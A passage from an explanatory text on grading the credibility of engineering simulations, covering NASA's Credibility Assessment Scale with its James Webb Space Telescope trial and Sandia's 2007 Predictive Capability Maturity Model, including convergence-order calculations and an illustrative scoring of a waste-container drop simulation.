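The researcher who did the hurricane study also scored it. Validation got only level 1 because the study treated the recorded tracks and wind speeds as exact. This assumption was convenient but would have been easy to drop, and the researcher thought the rest of the validation deserved level 4. Meeting the level 3 criteria would have added about 25 per cent to the effort, with a range from 1 to 100 per cent. Some of that work, such as managing the many versions of the input data, would have been easy and useful. Formal software quality assurance and external review would have at least doubled the effort in those areas and brought little benefit.

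### The Credibility Assessment Scale

NASA's permanent standard, issued in July 2008, replaced both trial scales with the Credibility Assessment Scale. The scale has eight factors and five levels, where level 0 means insufficient evidence. The table below shows what levels 1 and 4 require and the scores from a trial on the James Webb Space Telescope.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 | Webb score |
|---|---|---|---|
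| Verification | Conceptual and mathematical models checked | Numerical errors small for all important features | 1.3 |
| Validation | Agreement with textbook cases | Agreement with measurements of the real system in its real environment | 3.0 |
| Input pedigree | Inputs traceable to informal documents | Inputs agree with data from the real system | 3.0 |
| Results uncertainty | Qualitative estimate | Probabilistic estimate, including numerical error | 2.3 |
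| Results robustness | Qualitative estimate of sensitivities | Sensitivity known for most inputs, including all the key ones | 2.3 |
| Use history | Passes simple tests | De facto standard in its field | 4.0 |
| Management | Defined roles | Continual improvement based on measurements | 3.0 |
| People | Engineering or science degree | Extensive experience with this simulation | 4.0 |

Verification and validation concern the simulation in general, the next three factors concern its current use, and the last three are supporting evidence. The current version of the standard (NASA, 2024) separates the assessment of a simulation's capability from the assessment of its results.

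The scale assumes that more rigorous processes generally make a result more credible, if everything else, including the estimated uncertainty, is equal. NASA states this premise openly, and the Langley team shares it. Suppose that two teams both predict a value of 4.0 ± 0.1. One has validated its model and run it thousands of times, while the other has guessed the margin. The first team's prediction deserves more trust. Blattnig and colleagues accept that a less rigorous result will sometimes be closer to the truth, but they expect such cases to be exceptions on a well-chosen scale. That is plausible, but they give no data to support it. Such data would be hard to collect, because NASA relies on simulations most where it cannot measure the real system.

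Babula and colleagues stress that the scale, despite its name, does not measure credibility. The decision maker receives the best estimate, its uncertainty, the scores and any caveats, such as use of the model outside its assumptions, and then decides how much to believe the result. Blattnig and colleagues had wanted to call the quality being graded "rigor". NASA's developers considered "rigor", "maturity" and "quality", but according to Steele's *Dimensions of Credibility in Models and Simulations*, none of these words fully covered what leads someone to act on a result.

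### The weakest link

The first five factors combine the evidence itself with a score for technical review, and the overall score is the lowest of the eight:

factor score = (1 − w) × evidence + w × review, with w no greater than 0.3

overall score = minimum of the eight factor scores

The cap on w limits how much a good review can compensate for missing evidence. A factor with no evidence and a perfect review scores only 1.2. The formula treats neighbouring levels as equally spaced, though nothing in their definitions justifies this. Drafts of the standard also used a weighted average for the overall score. In the final review, NASA's Engineering Management Board replaced it with the minimum, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The Langley team favoured neither rule and wanted decision makers to see the scores separately.

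The Webb trial shows how much the choice matters. The telescope was too large to test as a whole on the ground, so NASA depended on simulations to predict how much vibrations would blur its images. In 2008 its engineers scored the structural model used for those predictions, assuming that all the tests planned before launch would go well. The average score was 2.9, but a low score for verification brought the overall score down to 1.3. The model ran on MSC NASTRAN, a commercial code. The vendor's documents showed that the code gave correct answers for simple beams and plates, which was enough for level 1. Level 2 required evidence of further software tests, which the team had not requested and the vendor might have refused to share. The same code scored 4 for use history because the aerospace industry relies on it.

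Using the minimum drew attention to the gap, which an average would have hidden, although the low score reflected missing documents more than any known fault in the code. The score also depended on which centre reviewed the work. A parallel team at NASA's Goddard centre checked the contractor's work, but Goddard also ran the project, so this counted as internal review and scored 2 for verification. If another centre had done the same checks, the review would have scored 4 and the overall score would have risen to 1.9.

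The engineers had also hoped to score the two complete simulations that use the structural model to predict blurring. They gave up because the scale has no rule for models that feed into one another. This omission was serious because NASA had intended the scale to address the concerns of a group that reviewed the shuttle's return to flight. That group had criticised NASA for building models without enough attention to how uncertainty passes from one to the next.

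### Resistance inside NASA

Steele calls credibility the most contentious topic in the standard. Zang (2010) reports in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that when NASA asked its ten centres in 2008 whether to adopt the standard, five agreed and five did not. Some opponents wanted no scale. The chief engineer insisted on one, but NASA left the standard optional. Steele replied to the complaint that the scores are subjective by saying that all modelling and decision-making involve subjective judgement. That is true, but it does not show that two assessors would give similar scores, which was a design goal of the Langley team. The papers on the hurricane and Webb trials give no scores from a second assessor.

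Cost was less of an obstacle than the critics feared, at least for well-organised teams. Lockheed Martin, which was building the Orion spacecraft, estimated that compliance would add 1 per cent to the cost of its simulation work, according to Zang. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, a later account by Zang, Barth and colleagues, puts the figure at a few per cent. Lockheed already held a high CMMI rating, so most of the required processes were in place. On the Ares I-X test rocket, one senior engineer read the standard, assessed the simulations and prepared a 20-slide briefing in about a day, which leaves little time to inspect the evidence behind the scores.

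Zang and colleagues report that some engineers also saw the scale as a challenge to their technical credibility, and that analysts objected most to the factor for people's qualifications, which strongly influenced decision makers. Webb's contractors were reluctant to let NASA share their scores. NASA's centres were happy to impose the standard on contractors but reluctant to apply it to their own work. Many engineers also lacked the knowledge and tools to estimate uncertainty. The standard let them state that they had no estimate, but few wanted to put that in writing.

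The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, supported the standard's other requirements but objected to the scale. Its project managers preferred to see the numerical results themselves. JPL used an optional checklist in its own reviews to assess whether a simulation had met the project's requirements.

### Evidence alone, or enough evidence

JPL's checklist and NASA's scale fall on opposite sides of the main design dispute, which is whether a grade should include a judgement of whether the simulation is accurate enough. Managers need to know this, and a grade that includes the answer seems to make their decision easier. The scales of Harmon and Youngblood, Logan and Nitta, and Pilch and colleagues all included some such judgement. Oberkampf and colleagues thought this was a mistake and called NASA's decision to leave it out "a major step forward".

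Their main objection is that such a grade can change even when the evidence has not. On Harmon and Youngblood's scale, ASME's model of the flying ball would be "accurate enough" for a tolerant user but not for a stricter one. A grade that changed with the requirements would not reliably record progress. Assessors are also probably more objective when they do not have a pass mark in mind.

Another reason was that NASA wanted scores to mean the same thing at every centre. Blattnig and colleagues argued that a scale that included a project's requirements would be little more than a checklist for that project. Their radiation example supports this. They considered uncertainty important for judging the danger to astronauts, but required only level 2 because the vehicle's designers had already expressed the radiation limit as a single calculated value. A grade based on meeting requirements would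 have given that project the top grade for a modest treatment of uncertainty.

A scale can keep the two judgements apart and still show adequacy. The Langley team's charts show the required level beside the achieved one, in green where the work meets the requirement, yellow where it falls one level short and red where it falls further. This is better than mixing the score and the requirement in one grade, because readers can compare the two themselves but could not recover the evidence from a mixed grade. The comparison depends on someone setting the requirement. The Webb project had set none, so nobody could say whether a score of 1.3 was a problem.

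NASA's separation was also incomplete. To reach most levels of validation, a simulation must compare "favorably" with the reference data, and each project decides in advance what counts as favourable. A project with lax criteria can therefore earn a higher score from the same data. Zang acknowledges this as the one exception to a uniform measure, but it affects validation, the factor that NASA's reviewers have traditionally examined most closely.

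### Where risk belongs

*Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (Pilch, 2006) presented an early version of Sandia's model that based its levels on how much risk the decision maker would accept. Its four columns ran from high risk tolerance, for exploratory studies, to high risk aversion, for formally approving a component. Customers could use these labels to see how much rigour to expect for each kind of decision, or how much risk they would accept by paying for less. Pilch maintained that the table still measured the maturity of the evidence, not the adequacy of the results.

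A year later Pilch co-authored the report in which Oberkampf and colleagues rejected the idea. They argued that estimating the likelihood and consequences of failure in a complex system is a large and costly study in itself, and that few people could interpret a grade that combined risk with maturity. They also argued that tolerance of risk varies between decision makers and is hard to quantify, and that comparing a risk with what someone finds acceptable brings requirements back into the score. These objections apply more to Pilch's column headings than to the cells beneath them, because most of the cells describe evidence, such as estimates of numerical error, and would read the same without any mention of risk.

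NASA used risk at an earlier stage, to decide which simulations needed an assessment at all. Its matrix combines the consequences of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, with the simulation's influence on that decision. A simulation must meet the standard if it controls a decision that lives depend on, and is exempt if its influence is negligible. Risk determines how much scrutiny a simulation gets, but not what its score means. Oberkampf and colleagues define their levels by the evidence, but they kept some of Pilch's guidance by noting which decisions each level commonly suits, from exploratory studies at level 0 to certification based mainly on simulation at level 3.

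## The Predictive Capability Maturity Model of 2007: six elements and four levels

Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model is a table whose six rows are the elements of a simulation effort, such as code verification, and whose four columns are levels of maturity from 0 to 3. Each cell describes the evidence a project should have at that level, and an assessor scores each element by deciding which description fits. Oberkampf and colleagues designed the table for large codes that solve partial differential equations. Each assessment covers one engineering application, so the same code can score differently in two projects.

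### What makes information useful

The Sandia team had found earlier scales hard to interpret, because a grade could describe either the process or the results. They saw this as a problem of information quality. A simulation gives decision makers information, which they may ignore or misuse if they cannot tell what it means. The team therefore turned to research from business computing on what people want from information.

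Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked people who use data at work what they value in it. A first survey of 137 people produced 179 attributes. Wang and Strong then asked 1,500 business school graduates to rate the importance of 118 attributes and received 355 usable replies. A statistical analysis of the ratings gave 20 broader dimensions. Another 30 people sorted these into groups, which left 15 dimensions in four categories.

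| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | Relevance, completeness, timeliness, amount of data, added value |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistency, conciseness |
| Accessibility | Access, security |

The complaint about earlier scales concerned interpretability, which belongs to the third category. Oberkampf and colleagues defined their own levels using the first two. They took accuracy, correctness and objectivity from the intrinsic category, and completeness, amount of information and level of detail from the contextual one. To move up the scale, a project needs both better evidence and more of it. They left out believability and reputation, which suits a scale meant to replace trust in well-known analysts.

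Wang and Strong's survey supplied terms for describing the levels but little evidence for them. Its respondents were business people, and their ratings cannot establish where one level of simulation maturity should end and the next begin. The Sandia team set those boundaries from its own experience and its reading of earlier schemes.

### The four levels

| Level | Evidence | Commonly suits |
|---|---|---|
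| 0 | Little or none; individual judgement and convenience decide | Low-consequence systems, exploratory studies, conceptual design |
| 1 | Some informal assessment, in general terms | Moderate consequences, some reliance on simulation, preliminary design |
| 2 | Some formal assessment, in detail | High consequences, heavy reliance on simulation, final design, support for formal approval |
| 3 | Formal assessment throughout, precise and complete | High-consequence decisions based mainly on simulation instead of full tests |

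The last column is guidance and does not affect the score. By that guidance, WAK's project would call for level 2 or 3, because the company wanted to draw conclusions about older waste containers that nobody had dropped.

In the table, every element requires some peer review at level 2 and independent review at level 3, meaning formal review by the customer or by people outside the organisation. NASA's scale let a good review add to a factor's score, but on Sandia's scale a team with excellent evidence and no reviewers does not fully meet level 2.

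Sandia's report is inconsistent about who the reviewers should be. In the executive summary, level 2 involves an external review group. In the body, the group is internal, and even an informal review is enough under the descriptions of the individual elements. The summary and the body both include some internal review at level 1, but the table does not. The body probably gives the intended rule for level 2, since it agrees with the detailed descriptions of all six elements. A team whose only reviewers are colleagues can fully reach level 2 under the body's rule but not under the summary's. Whether reviewers were internal or external also limited the Webb telescope's score on NASA's scale.

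### The 24 cells

Oberkampf and colleagues started with four groups of activities, chosen to overlap as little as possible. They then separated geometry from physics, and validation from uncertainty quantification, which gave six elements. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) still describes the model using the same six elements.

The table below condenses the cells. It leaves out peer review, which is the same in every row, and the phrase "judgment only", which appears in every cell at level 0.

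| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little or no detail of the system and its surroundings | Main components defined, with major simplifications | Main and some minor components well defined, with limited simplifications | All components as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Models of unknown form or simply fitted to data; no coupling | Some physics-based models, calibrated on related systems; little coupling | Physics-based models of all important processes; much calibration; one-way coupling | Physics-based models throughout; minimal calibration; sound basis for extrapolation; two-way coupling |
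| Code verification | Minimal testing; little or no software quality control | Managed software; routine tests; some comparisons with known solutions | Observed order of convergence for some algorithms; known solutions for some features | Observed order for all important algorithms; rigorous known solutions for all important features |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Qualitative estimate of numerical error; analysts check their own inputs and outputs | Estimated error small for some quantities of interest; independent check of inputs and outputs | Error small for all important quantities; independent reproduction of important runs |
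| Model validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Measured accuracy, but not for directly relevant cases; large or unknown experimental uncertainty | Measured accuracy for some key quantities; experimental uncertainty well known for most separate effects tests but not for integral tests | Measured accuracy for all important quantities in directly relevant conditions; experimental uncertainty well known for all tests |
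| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Fixed inputs only; uncertainty and sensitivity ignored | Both kinds of uncertainty propagated together; informal sensitivity study; many strong assumptions | Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separated; sensitivities calculated for most parameters; sampling error known; some strong assumptions | Both kinds treated in full; sensitivity to parameters and models; small sampling error; no significant assumptions |

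To reach a given level, a project has to meet the descriptions at that level and at all lower levels. This can only apply to the achievements described, because some cells also list shortcomings, such as large experimental uncertainty, that a project should no longer have at higher levels.

### Representation and geometric fidelity

The assessor asks which features of the real system the analysts have left out or simplified. At level 0, they chose the geometry for convenience. Level 1 requires measured dimensions for the main components, though the model may still ignore gaps, changes of material and surface finish. At level 2, the model includes most components and any important flaws from assembly, wear or damage. At level 3, it represents the system as built, down to the smallest scale that matters for the physics being modeled.

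The geometric detail a model needs depends on the physics. A change of material along a missile's skin affects how the structure vibrates but may make no difference to the airflow. Design software therefore cannot produce a suitable geometry automatically, and specialists have to adapt the drawings for each type of analysis. Oberkampf and colleagues wrote in 2007 that there was no process for verifying that the geometry loaded into a calculation was correct and consistent with the assumptions about the physics.

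Computing power had made high levels easier to reach. Pilch shows that Sandia's structural models grew from 200 degrees of freedom (the unknowns the computer solves for) to more than 10 million in about ten years. But a feature can take a lot of computing to include and have no effect on the answer. Pilch's 2006 version of the table let a team reach the top column with a simpler model if it had justified the simplification against the most detailed one. The 2007 table has no such option. A team that has shown that a row of fasteners does not affect the result may lose marks for leaving it out, even though it knows more about its model than a team that included every fastener without checking.

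In WAK's model, the steel box would score well on this element. Replacing the lead blocks with uniform sand was a clear simplification, which the engineers justified by judgement.

### Physics and material model fidelity

The second element covers how fundamental the models are and how much the analysts had to calibrate them, that is, adjust their parameters to match measurements. A fully empirical model is a statistical fit to data and belongs at level 0. Semi-empirical models, which are typical of level 1, obey some physical laws but depend heavily on fitted parameters. For example, reactor engineers have long divided a cooling system into a few large volumes, applied conservation of mass, momentum and energy to each, and used experiments to fit the flow of heat. At level 2, all important processes have physics-based models, and at level 3 these need little calibration.

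This order reflects how well models extrapolate. A fitted curve is reliable only within the range of its data, while a conservation law also holds outside it. In Pilch's example of low fidelity, analysts adjust a structure's overall stiffness and damping until the model matches a blast test, then use the model to predict the structure's response under different conditions. The two parameters are "knobs that act as surrogates for missing or unknown physics", and nobody knows whether the same settings suit another blast. In the better approach, analysts first test the joints and the foam packing separately, build a model of each, and keep the blast test to check the whole model.

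Level 2 still allows much calibration, but only of the model's inputs. An analyst may adjust the stiffness of a joint within the range the tests support, but may not multiply the predicted strain by 1.2 to compensate for an earlier prediction that was too low. Correcting the output hides the fault in the model without showing where it is.

The levels also depend on coupling, which is how the models of different physical effects influence one another. When a fire heats a steel container, for example, a one-way coupling includes the weakening of the steel by heat but not the effect of the steel's deformation on the heating. A two-way coupling includes both, since the buckling steel may open a gap that lets in more heat. Level 2 requires one-way coupling, and level 3 requires two-way coupling of all physical processes. The level 3 requirement seems too strict, since some effects run in only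 one direction. Oberkampf and colleagues advise assessors to relate the judgement closely to the project's PIRT, the experts' ranking of physical effects, which would show which interactions matter.

### Code verification

For the code verification element, assessors look for weak algorithms, programming errors and poor software practices that could corrupt the results. The element covers both software quality engineering, such as version control and routine tests, and checking that the algorithms solve the equations correctly. Oberkampf and colleagues observe that computer scientists have shown little interest in the second activity, so a code can have excellent software management and still solve its equations badly.

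Level 1 therefore consists mostly of good software practice, plus a few comparisons with benchmarks, which are highly accurate solutions to test problems. From level 2 the team also has to find the observed order of convergence, the rate at which the error actually shrinks on finer meshes. If E is the error against a known solution and each mesh is r times finer than the one before, then

p = ln(E(coarse) / E(fine)) / ln r

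A small error on one mesh is weak evidence that a code is correct, because a faulty code can also come close to the right answer. A faulty code is much less likely to approach the answer at the rate that theory predicts. Pilch reports a test of this rate for a radiation code, using a manufactured solution with an expected order of 3.0. The observed order was 2.93 on a mesh of quadrilaterals and 2.89 on one type of triangular mesh, but only 2.18 on another. The first two results support the code, and the third needs explaining. In the table, level 3 requires tests "to determine the observed order", which a team could claim to have done even if the order was wrong, but Oberkampf and colleagues make the expected rate the goal in their general discussion.

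Analysts also have to design the test carefully. The plasma code in *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) is second-order in space but only first-order in time, so its error has the form Ah² + BΔt, where h is the cell size and Δt the time step. Halving both h and Δt cuts the first term to a quarter but the second only to a half. On fine meshes the second term dominates, and a correct code appears to be first-order. Analysts can avoid this by quartering the time step whenever they halve the cell size.

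For some types of code, researchers are still developing suitable tests. In *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions*, Freno, McDoniel and colleagues at Sandia (2026) test plasma codes that track many particles and simulate random collisions between them. The random noise obscures the error from the mesh, and a collision changes a few particles drastically but leaves most unchanged. The researchers run the collision algorithm many times at each time step, average the changes in velocity and compare the result with a manufactured solution. They demonstrate the method on code with and without programming errors. Few earlier examples existed for such codes, so a plasma team in 2007 might have missed level 3 because nobody had worked out the tests.

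Comparing one code with another is easier but much weaker evidence. Pilch explains why with an inequality:

|code 1 − truth| ≤ |code 1 − code 2| + |code 2 − truth|

Close agreement makes the first term on the right small, but the second may still be large. If someone has verified code 2 properly, Pilch asks, why not run code 1 on the same tests? Oberkampf and colleagues likewise rank manufactured solutions first among four types of benchmark, and numerical solutions of partial differential equations last.

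A team moves from level 2 to level 3 by testing all the important features instead of only some. Features that work separately can fail together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Pilch gives the example of an application that uses ten features, which can occur in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Three tests use four, two and four of the features. Together they include every feature but cover only 15 + 3 + 15 = 33 combinations, or about 3.2 per cent. Most of the untested combinations probably don't matter, but a claim to have tested every feature may still mean little. Pilch's top column explicitly included interactions. The 2007 table does not, though the accompanying text mentions two-way coupling as a feature to test.

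### Solution verification

For this element, the assessor asks whether numerical errors or human mistakes are corrupting a particular calculation. Numerical errors come from the mesh and time steps, from stopping an iterative calculation too early, and from drawing too few random samples.

At level 1, analysts typically refine the mesh and see whether the answer changes. Pilch shows a structural model whose response to shock differed by at most 5 per cent between two meshes. This difference does not measure the error, because an analyst could make it as small as desired by choosing a second mesh almost identical to the first. Level 2 requires an estimate of the error, which normally takes at least three meshes when the exact answer is unknown.

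The NPARC Alliance's tutorial *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, hosted by NASA, describes an example in which analysts simulated the flow through an engine inlet to find the pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that the inlet preserves. They ran the simulation on a series of meshes, each with cells half the size of those in the previous one.

| Mesh | Relative cell size | Pressure recovery |
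|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 0.96178 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.96854 |
| Fine | 1 | 0.97050 |

The first refinement changed the result by 0.00676 and the second by 0.00196. The observed order follows from the ratio of the two changes:

p = ln(0.00676 / 0.00196) / ln 2 ≈ 1.79

The method was second-order in theory, so the second change should have been a quarter of the first. The tutorial attributes the shortfall to such causes as uneven cells and shock waves. Richardson extrapolation with the observed order gives an estimate for an infinitely fine mesh:

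0.97050 + 0.00196 / (2¹·⁷⁹ − 1) ≈ 0.97130

The estimated error on the fine mesh is therefore about 0.0008. Assuming the theoretical order would have given 0.00065, which is too low. For reporting, the NPARC Alliance multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.25, which gives an error band of about 0.1 per cent.

The calculation works only if the results approach a limit steadily. If they jump above and below it, the ratio is negative and has no logarithm. Salas and Atkins write in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals* that an order calculated from a single overall output, such as the drag on a body, can also be wrong, because the error in computing that output mixes with the error from the mesh. Pressure recovery is such an output, so the figure of 1.79 needs some caution.

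At level 2, the estimated error must be small for some quantities of interest under some conditions of the application. At level 3, it must be small for all the important quantities over the whole range of conditions. This is one place where a higher level does require a more accurate calculation, though only in the sense of a closer solution to the equations. Oberkampf and colleagues justify the exception on the grounds that numerical error can be mistaken for faulty physics during validation. They do not say how small the error must be, so assessors have the same freedom as with NASA's requirement that a simulation compare "favorably" with its reference data.

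Protection against human error also increases with each level. Analysts first check their own inputs and outputs, then someone with a degree of independence checks them, and at level 3 independent analysts reproduce the important runs with the same software. This can catch a wrong plate thickness or a misread result, but not a bug in the shared code, which code verification is meant to find. The description leaves open whether the second team prepares its own inputs. If it reruns the original files, it will repeat any mistake they contain.

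### Model validation

The fifth element covers how carefully the team has measured the model's accuracy. Poor agreement with experiment does not lower the score if the comparison was careful. Assessors consider how well the experimenters knew the conditions and uncertainties of their tests, and how closely the tests resembled the application.

Because full tests are expensive, the evidence usually forms a hierarchy. In one of Pilch's examples, engineers measure the properties of a joint, then validate a model of a single joint and then of a structure with several joints. Next they test a mock-up that also contains an object embedded in foam, and finally the full system. Each step has fewer, more complex tests. The aim is to get the "right answer for the right reason", since errors in two parts of the model that cancel each other out in the full test should show up in the simpler ones.

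At level 1, the team has some numerical comparisons, but for the wrong quantities or in conditions unlike those of the application. Level 2 adds comparisons for key quantities from separate effects tests and a limited number of integral tests. Level 3 requires comparisons for all the important quantities, an extensive set of tests of both kinds, and integral tests very similar to the application.

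WAK's evidence does not fit this order. Its drop tests closely resembled the intended use, and such a close match belongs near the top of the scale. But its engineers published curves for readers to compare by eye, without the numerical measure of accuracy that even level 1 requires. The second column of Pilch's 2006 table allowed such qualitative comparisons. The 2007 levels combine the relevance of the tests and the measurement of accuracy in a single sequence, although a project can be strong in one and weak in the other.

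Oberkampf (2007), in *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*, proposed a way to do the measuring. A simulation with uncertain inputs gives a spread of predicted temperatures, say, and repeated experiments give a spread of measured ones. Each can be drawn as a cumulative distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and shows the share of values below each temperature. The metric d is the area between the predicted curve F and the measured curve S:

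d = ∫ |F(T) − S(T)| dT

The result is in degrees, so an engineer can judge it directly. The metric also detects a prediction with the right average but too wide or too narrow a spread, which a comparison of averages would miss. The 2007 table requires a quantitative comparison but does not prescribe this metric.

At level 3, most predictions of integral tests and some predictions of separate effects tests should also be blind, meaning that the analysts commit to them before seeing the measurements. The analysts still need the test conditions, such as the drop height, which are inputs to the model. Blind prediction prevents them from adjusting the model, even unconsciously, to match the measurements. A blind prediction of internal cracking would have made WAK's third drop a better test of the engineers' explanation. The requirement for blind prediction appears only in the text, so an assessor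 who uses only the table will miss it.

### Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis

The last element grades how thoroughly the team has identified uncertainties and traced their effect on the results. At level 0, analysts run the model with fixed inputs and perhaps try a few "what if" cases. At level 1, they propagate uncertainties but do not distinguish aleatory uncertainty (random variation) from epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). They also tend to make convenient assumptions, for instance that every input follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others.

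ASME's example of the flying ball would stop at level 1, because its single standard deviation combined both kinds of uncertainty. To reach level 2, the analyst would have to separate them, for example by choosing a drag coefficient from the possible range, simulating thousands of launches with it, and repeating this for other coefficients. Each coefficient gives a distribution of distances. The spread within one distribution shows how much launches vary, and the differences between distributions show how much the analyst could learn by measuring the drag.

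Level 2 also requires a sensitivity analysis of most parameters. Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish two purposes for it. A designer wants to know which inputs have the largest effect on the output, while someone planning experiments wants to know which contribute most to its uncertainty. These can be different inputs, because an input with a large effect adds little uncertainty if engineers already know its value precisely.

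Random sampling introduces its own error, which analysts can see by repeating the study with different random numbers. Level 2 requires them to estimate this error, and level 3 requires them to show that it is small. Level 3 also extends the sensitivity analysis to the form of the model and requires a detailed study of any uncertainty added by extrapolating beyond the tests. The condition that no significant assumptions remain is probably the hardest in the table to meet, because extrapolation always assumes something about how the model behaves where nobody has tested it, and assessors have to decide whether that assumption is significant.

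### What the table leaves out

Oberkampf and colleagues left documentation, traceability and reproducibility out of the levels. They considered all three important, and noted that regulators require them for reactors and nuclear waste repositories, but argued that they prove only that evidence exists and do not measure its quality. The distinction is logical but awkward in practice, since a validation score of 3 is of little use to an outsider who cannot find the experiments behind it. The exclusion is also incomplete, because level 3 in solution verification requires runs to be independently reproduced.

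The survey on information quality offers mixed support. Wang and Strong dropped traceability from their list because people did not rate it highly or agree on where it belonged. But managers at an investment firm who used the finished framework found that the firm's data users needed more information about sources to judge how far to believe the data.

The model also has no element for identifying scenarios, the events that a system must survive. In a talk six months earlier, in April 2007, Oberkampf had put this first among the elements of predictive capability, arguing that a prediction should help to answer what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. Scenarios now appear only in the text on uncertainty quantification, as one of many uncertain inputs. An assessor who relied on the 24 cells could therefore give high scores to a careful simulation of a fire when the greater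 danger was a flood.

The table also leaves out the analyst's skill. NASA made people's qualifications one of its eight factors, and an earlier Sandia scheme for weapons calculations had listed qualified practitioners among its four main ingredients. In the 2007 table, experience appears only at level 0, as a substitute for evidence. The omission follows from the argument that no individual can vouch for a large analysis, and it avoids the resentment that NASA's factor caused. But skill affects every row, because someone has to choose the simplifications, design the meshes and recognise a suspicious result. The table relies on peer reviewers to catch poor choices, but it doesn't require reviewers at level 1.

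## How the 2007 model assigns, limits and combines scores

Oberkampf and colleagues want each element of Sandia's model scored by people who know that element in detail. A code developer might score code verification, for example, and an experimenter might score validation. On a smaller project, one manager may know enough to score all six elements. These scorers understand the evidence, but they have usually produced it too, which gives them a reason to be generous. The table requires peer review only from level 2 upwards, so it offers little protection against an inflated score of 1.

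Most assessors in the early trials were also unfamiliar with many of the concepts in the table. The Sandia team welcomed this as a chance for the assessors to learn, but a project's first scores may therefore come from people who don't yet fully understand the levels. *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Eckert, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) describes a later practice in which the whole team discusses each element with a facilitator.

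The scores must describe the work as it stands, not what the team has nearly finished or what would look good in a programme review. The Webb telescope's scores on NASA's scale, however, were a forecast. Babula and colleagues acknowledge that validation and input data would have scored rather low at the time because very little hardware testing had been done. A forecast like this helps with planning, but a manager who mistook it for a current assessment would be relying on tests that hadn't happened yet.

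### Whole and fractional scores

Because the descriptions are cumulative, a project that meets everything up to level 2 but nothing at level 3 scores 2. In the trials, projects often met only some of the descriptions at a level, so the Sandia team allowed scores in tenths. A project that meets all of level 1 and half of level 2 scores 1.5.

Blattnig and colleagues at NASA Langley allowed only whole-number scores, with no partial credit. They also kept the number of characteristics in each category small, because it is hard to choose one score for a project that does well on some characteristics and badly on others. Whole numbers are easier to defend, but they don't show progress between levels, which matters to a manager who follows a project from year to year.

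Scores in tenths are less precise than they look, because the model does not set weights for the descriptions at each level. Level 2 of solution verification, for example, requires an independent check, a peer review and an error estimate. If a team has the first two but no error estimate, an assessor who counts descriptions would give it 1.7, while one who considers the estimate the main point of the element might give it 1.2. A score of 1.5 therefore means little more than "somewhere between levels 1 and 2".

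### The limit on validation and uncertainty scores

Assessors have to score code verification and solution verification first, because the lower of the two limits the scores for validation and for uncertainty quantification:

validation score ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

uncertainty score ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

A comparison with experiment is only as reliable as the code and the calculation behind it, and Oberkampf and colleagues had found that assumptions about both were often unfounded. If assessors judge a project's validation to be at level 3 but its solution verification to be at level 0, they have to record level 2 for validation.

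The rule can change a score only when at least one verification element is below 1. The limit is 2 when the lower verification score is 0, 2.5 when it is 0.5, and 3, the top of the scale, when it is 1. For whole-number scores, the rule means only that neither validation nor uncertainty quantification can reach 3 while either verification element is at 0.

This limit is lenient, given the argument behind it. At level 1 of solution verification, a team has only a qualitative idea of its numerical error, so an analyst who had never calculated the numerical error in the flight of ASME's ball could still score 3 for validation. A limit of one level above the verification score would fit the argument better.

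A stricter limit would also make scores harder to interpret, because a limited score no longer describes the validation work itself. A score of 2 might mean that the team did level 2 work, or that it did level 3 work with a code that nobody had tested. Readers cannot tell which unless the assessors also record their original judgement.

### Scoring the container model

WAK's simulation of falling waste containers shows how much judgement the procedure requires. The scores below are illustrative. They include no credit for peer review, although a formal review by WAK, Arup's customer, would have counted as independent.

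| Element | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Detailed steel box; lead blocks replaced by uniform sand; rigid foundation | 1.5 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Newton's law solved throughout; simple steel model; most concrete parameters generated by the software | 1.5 |
| Code verification | Commercial code, assuming that the vendor's tests meet level 1 | 1 |
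| Solution verification | Reasons given for the choice of mesh, but no series of finer meshes | 0.5 |
| Model validation | Three drops of a real container, compared with the simulation by eye | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | A few runs with bounding assumptions about damage | 0 |

For geometry and physics, the simulation clearly passes level 1 and meets part of level 2. The score for code verification depends on documents from the vendor of LS-Dyna, and if WAK could not obtain them, an assessor might have to give 0. The half point for solution verification is based on the assumption that the engineers checked their own inputs and outputs. The runs with bounding assumptions resemble the "what if" studies that the 2007 model places at level 0.

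Validation is the hardest to score. The tests were highly relevant, but the engineers published no numerical measure of accuracy, so a strict assessor must score it below 1. The model has no rule for a project that meets part of a high level but misses part of a low one, so a more lenient assessor could reasonably give 1.5, a whole level more for the same evidence. Eckert and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking project teams separately whether the comparisons were quantitative and how far the application lies from the tests.

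The low score is also a poor guide to how much work remains. WAK already had the strain measurements, so its engineers could have compared them with the simulation's results without dropping another box. A project with no measurements might also score 0.5 or less, but it would need a test programme to raise its score.

The lower verification score is 0.5, which limits the validation score to 2.5, far above the recorded score. The limit would matter only if WAK greatly improved its validation without also working on the mesh. WAK's plan to adapt the model to its older containers does not raise the scores, because the assessment covers only existing work.

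### Assessed and required levels

After the assessment, the project can use the same descriptions to decide which level each element needs for the intended use. Oberkampf and colleagues give the following example.

| Element | Assessed | Required | Shortfall | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
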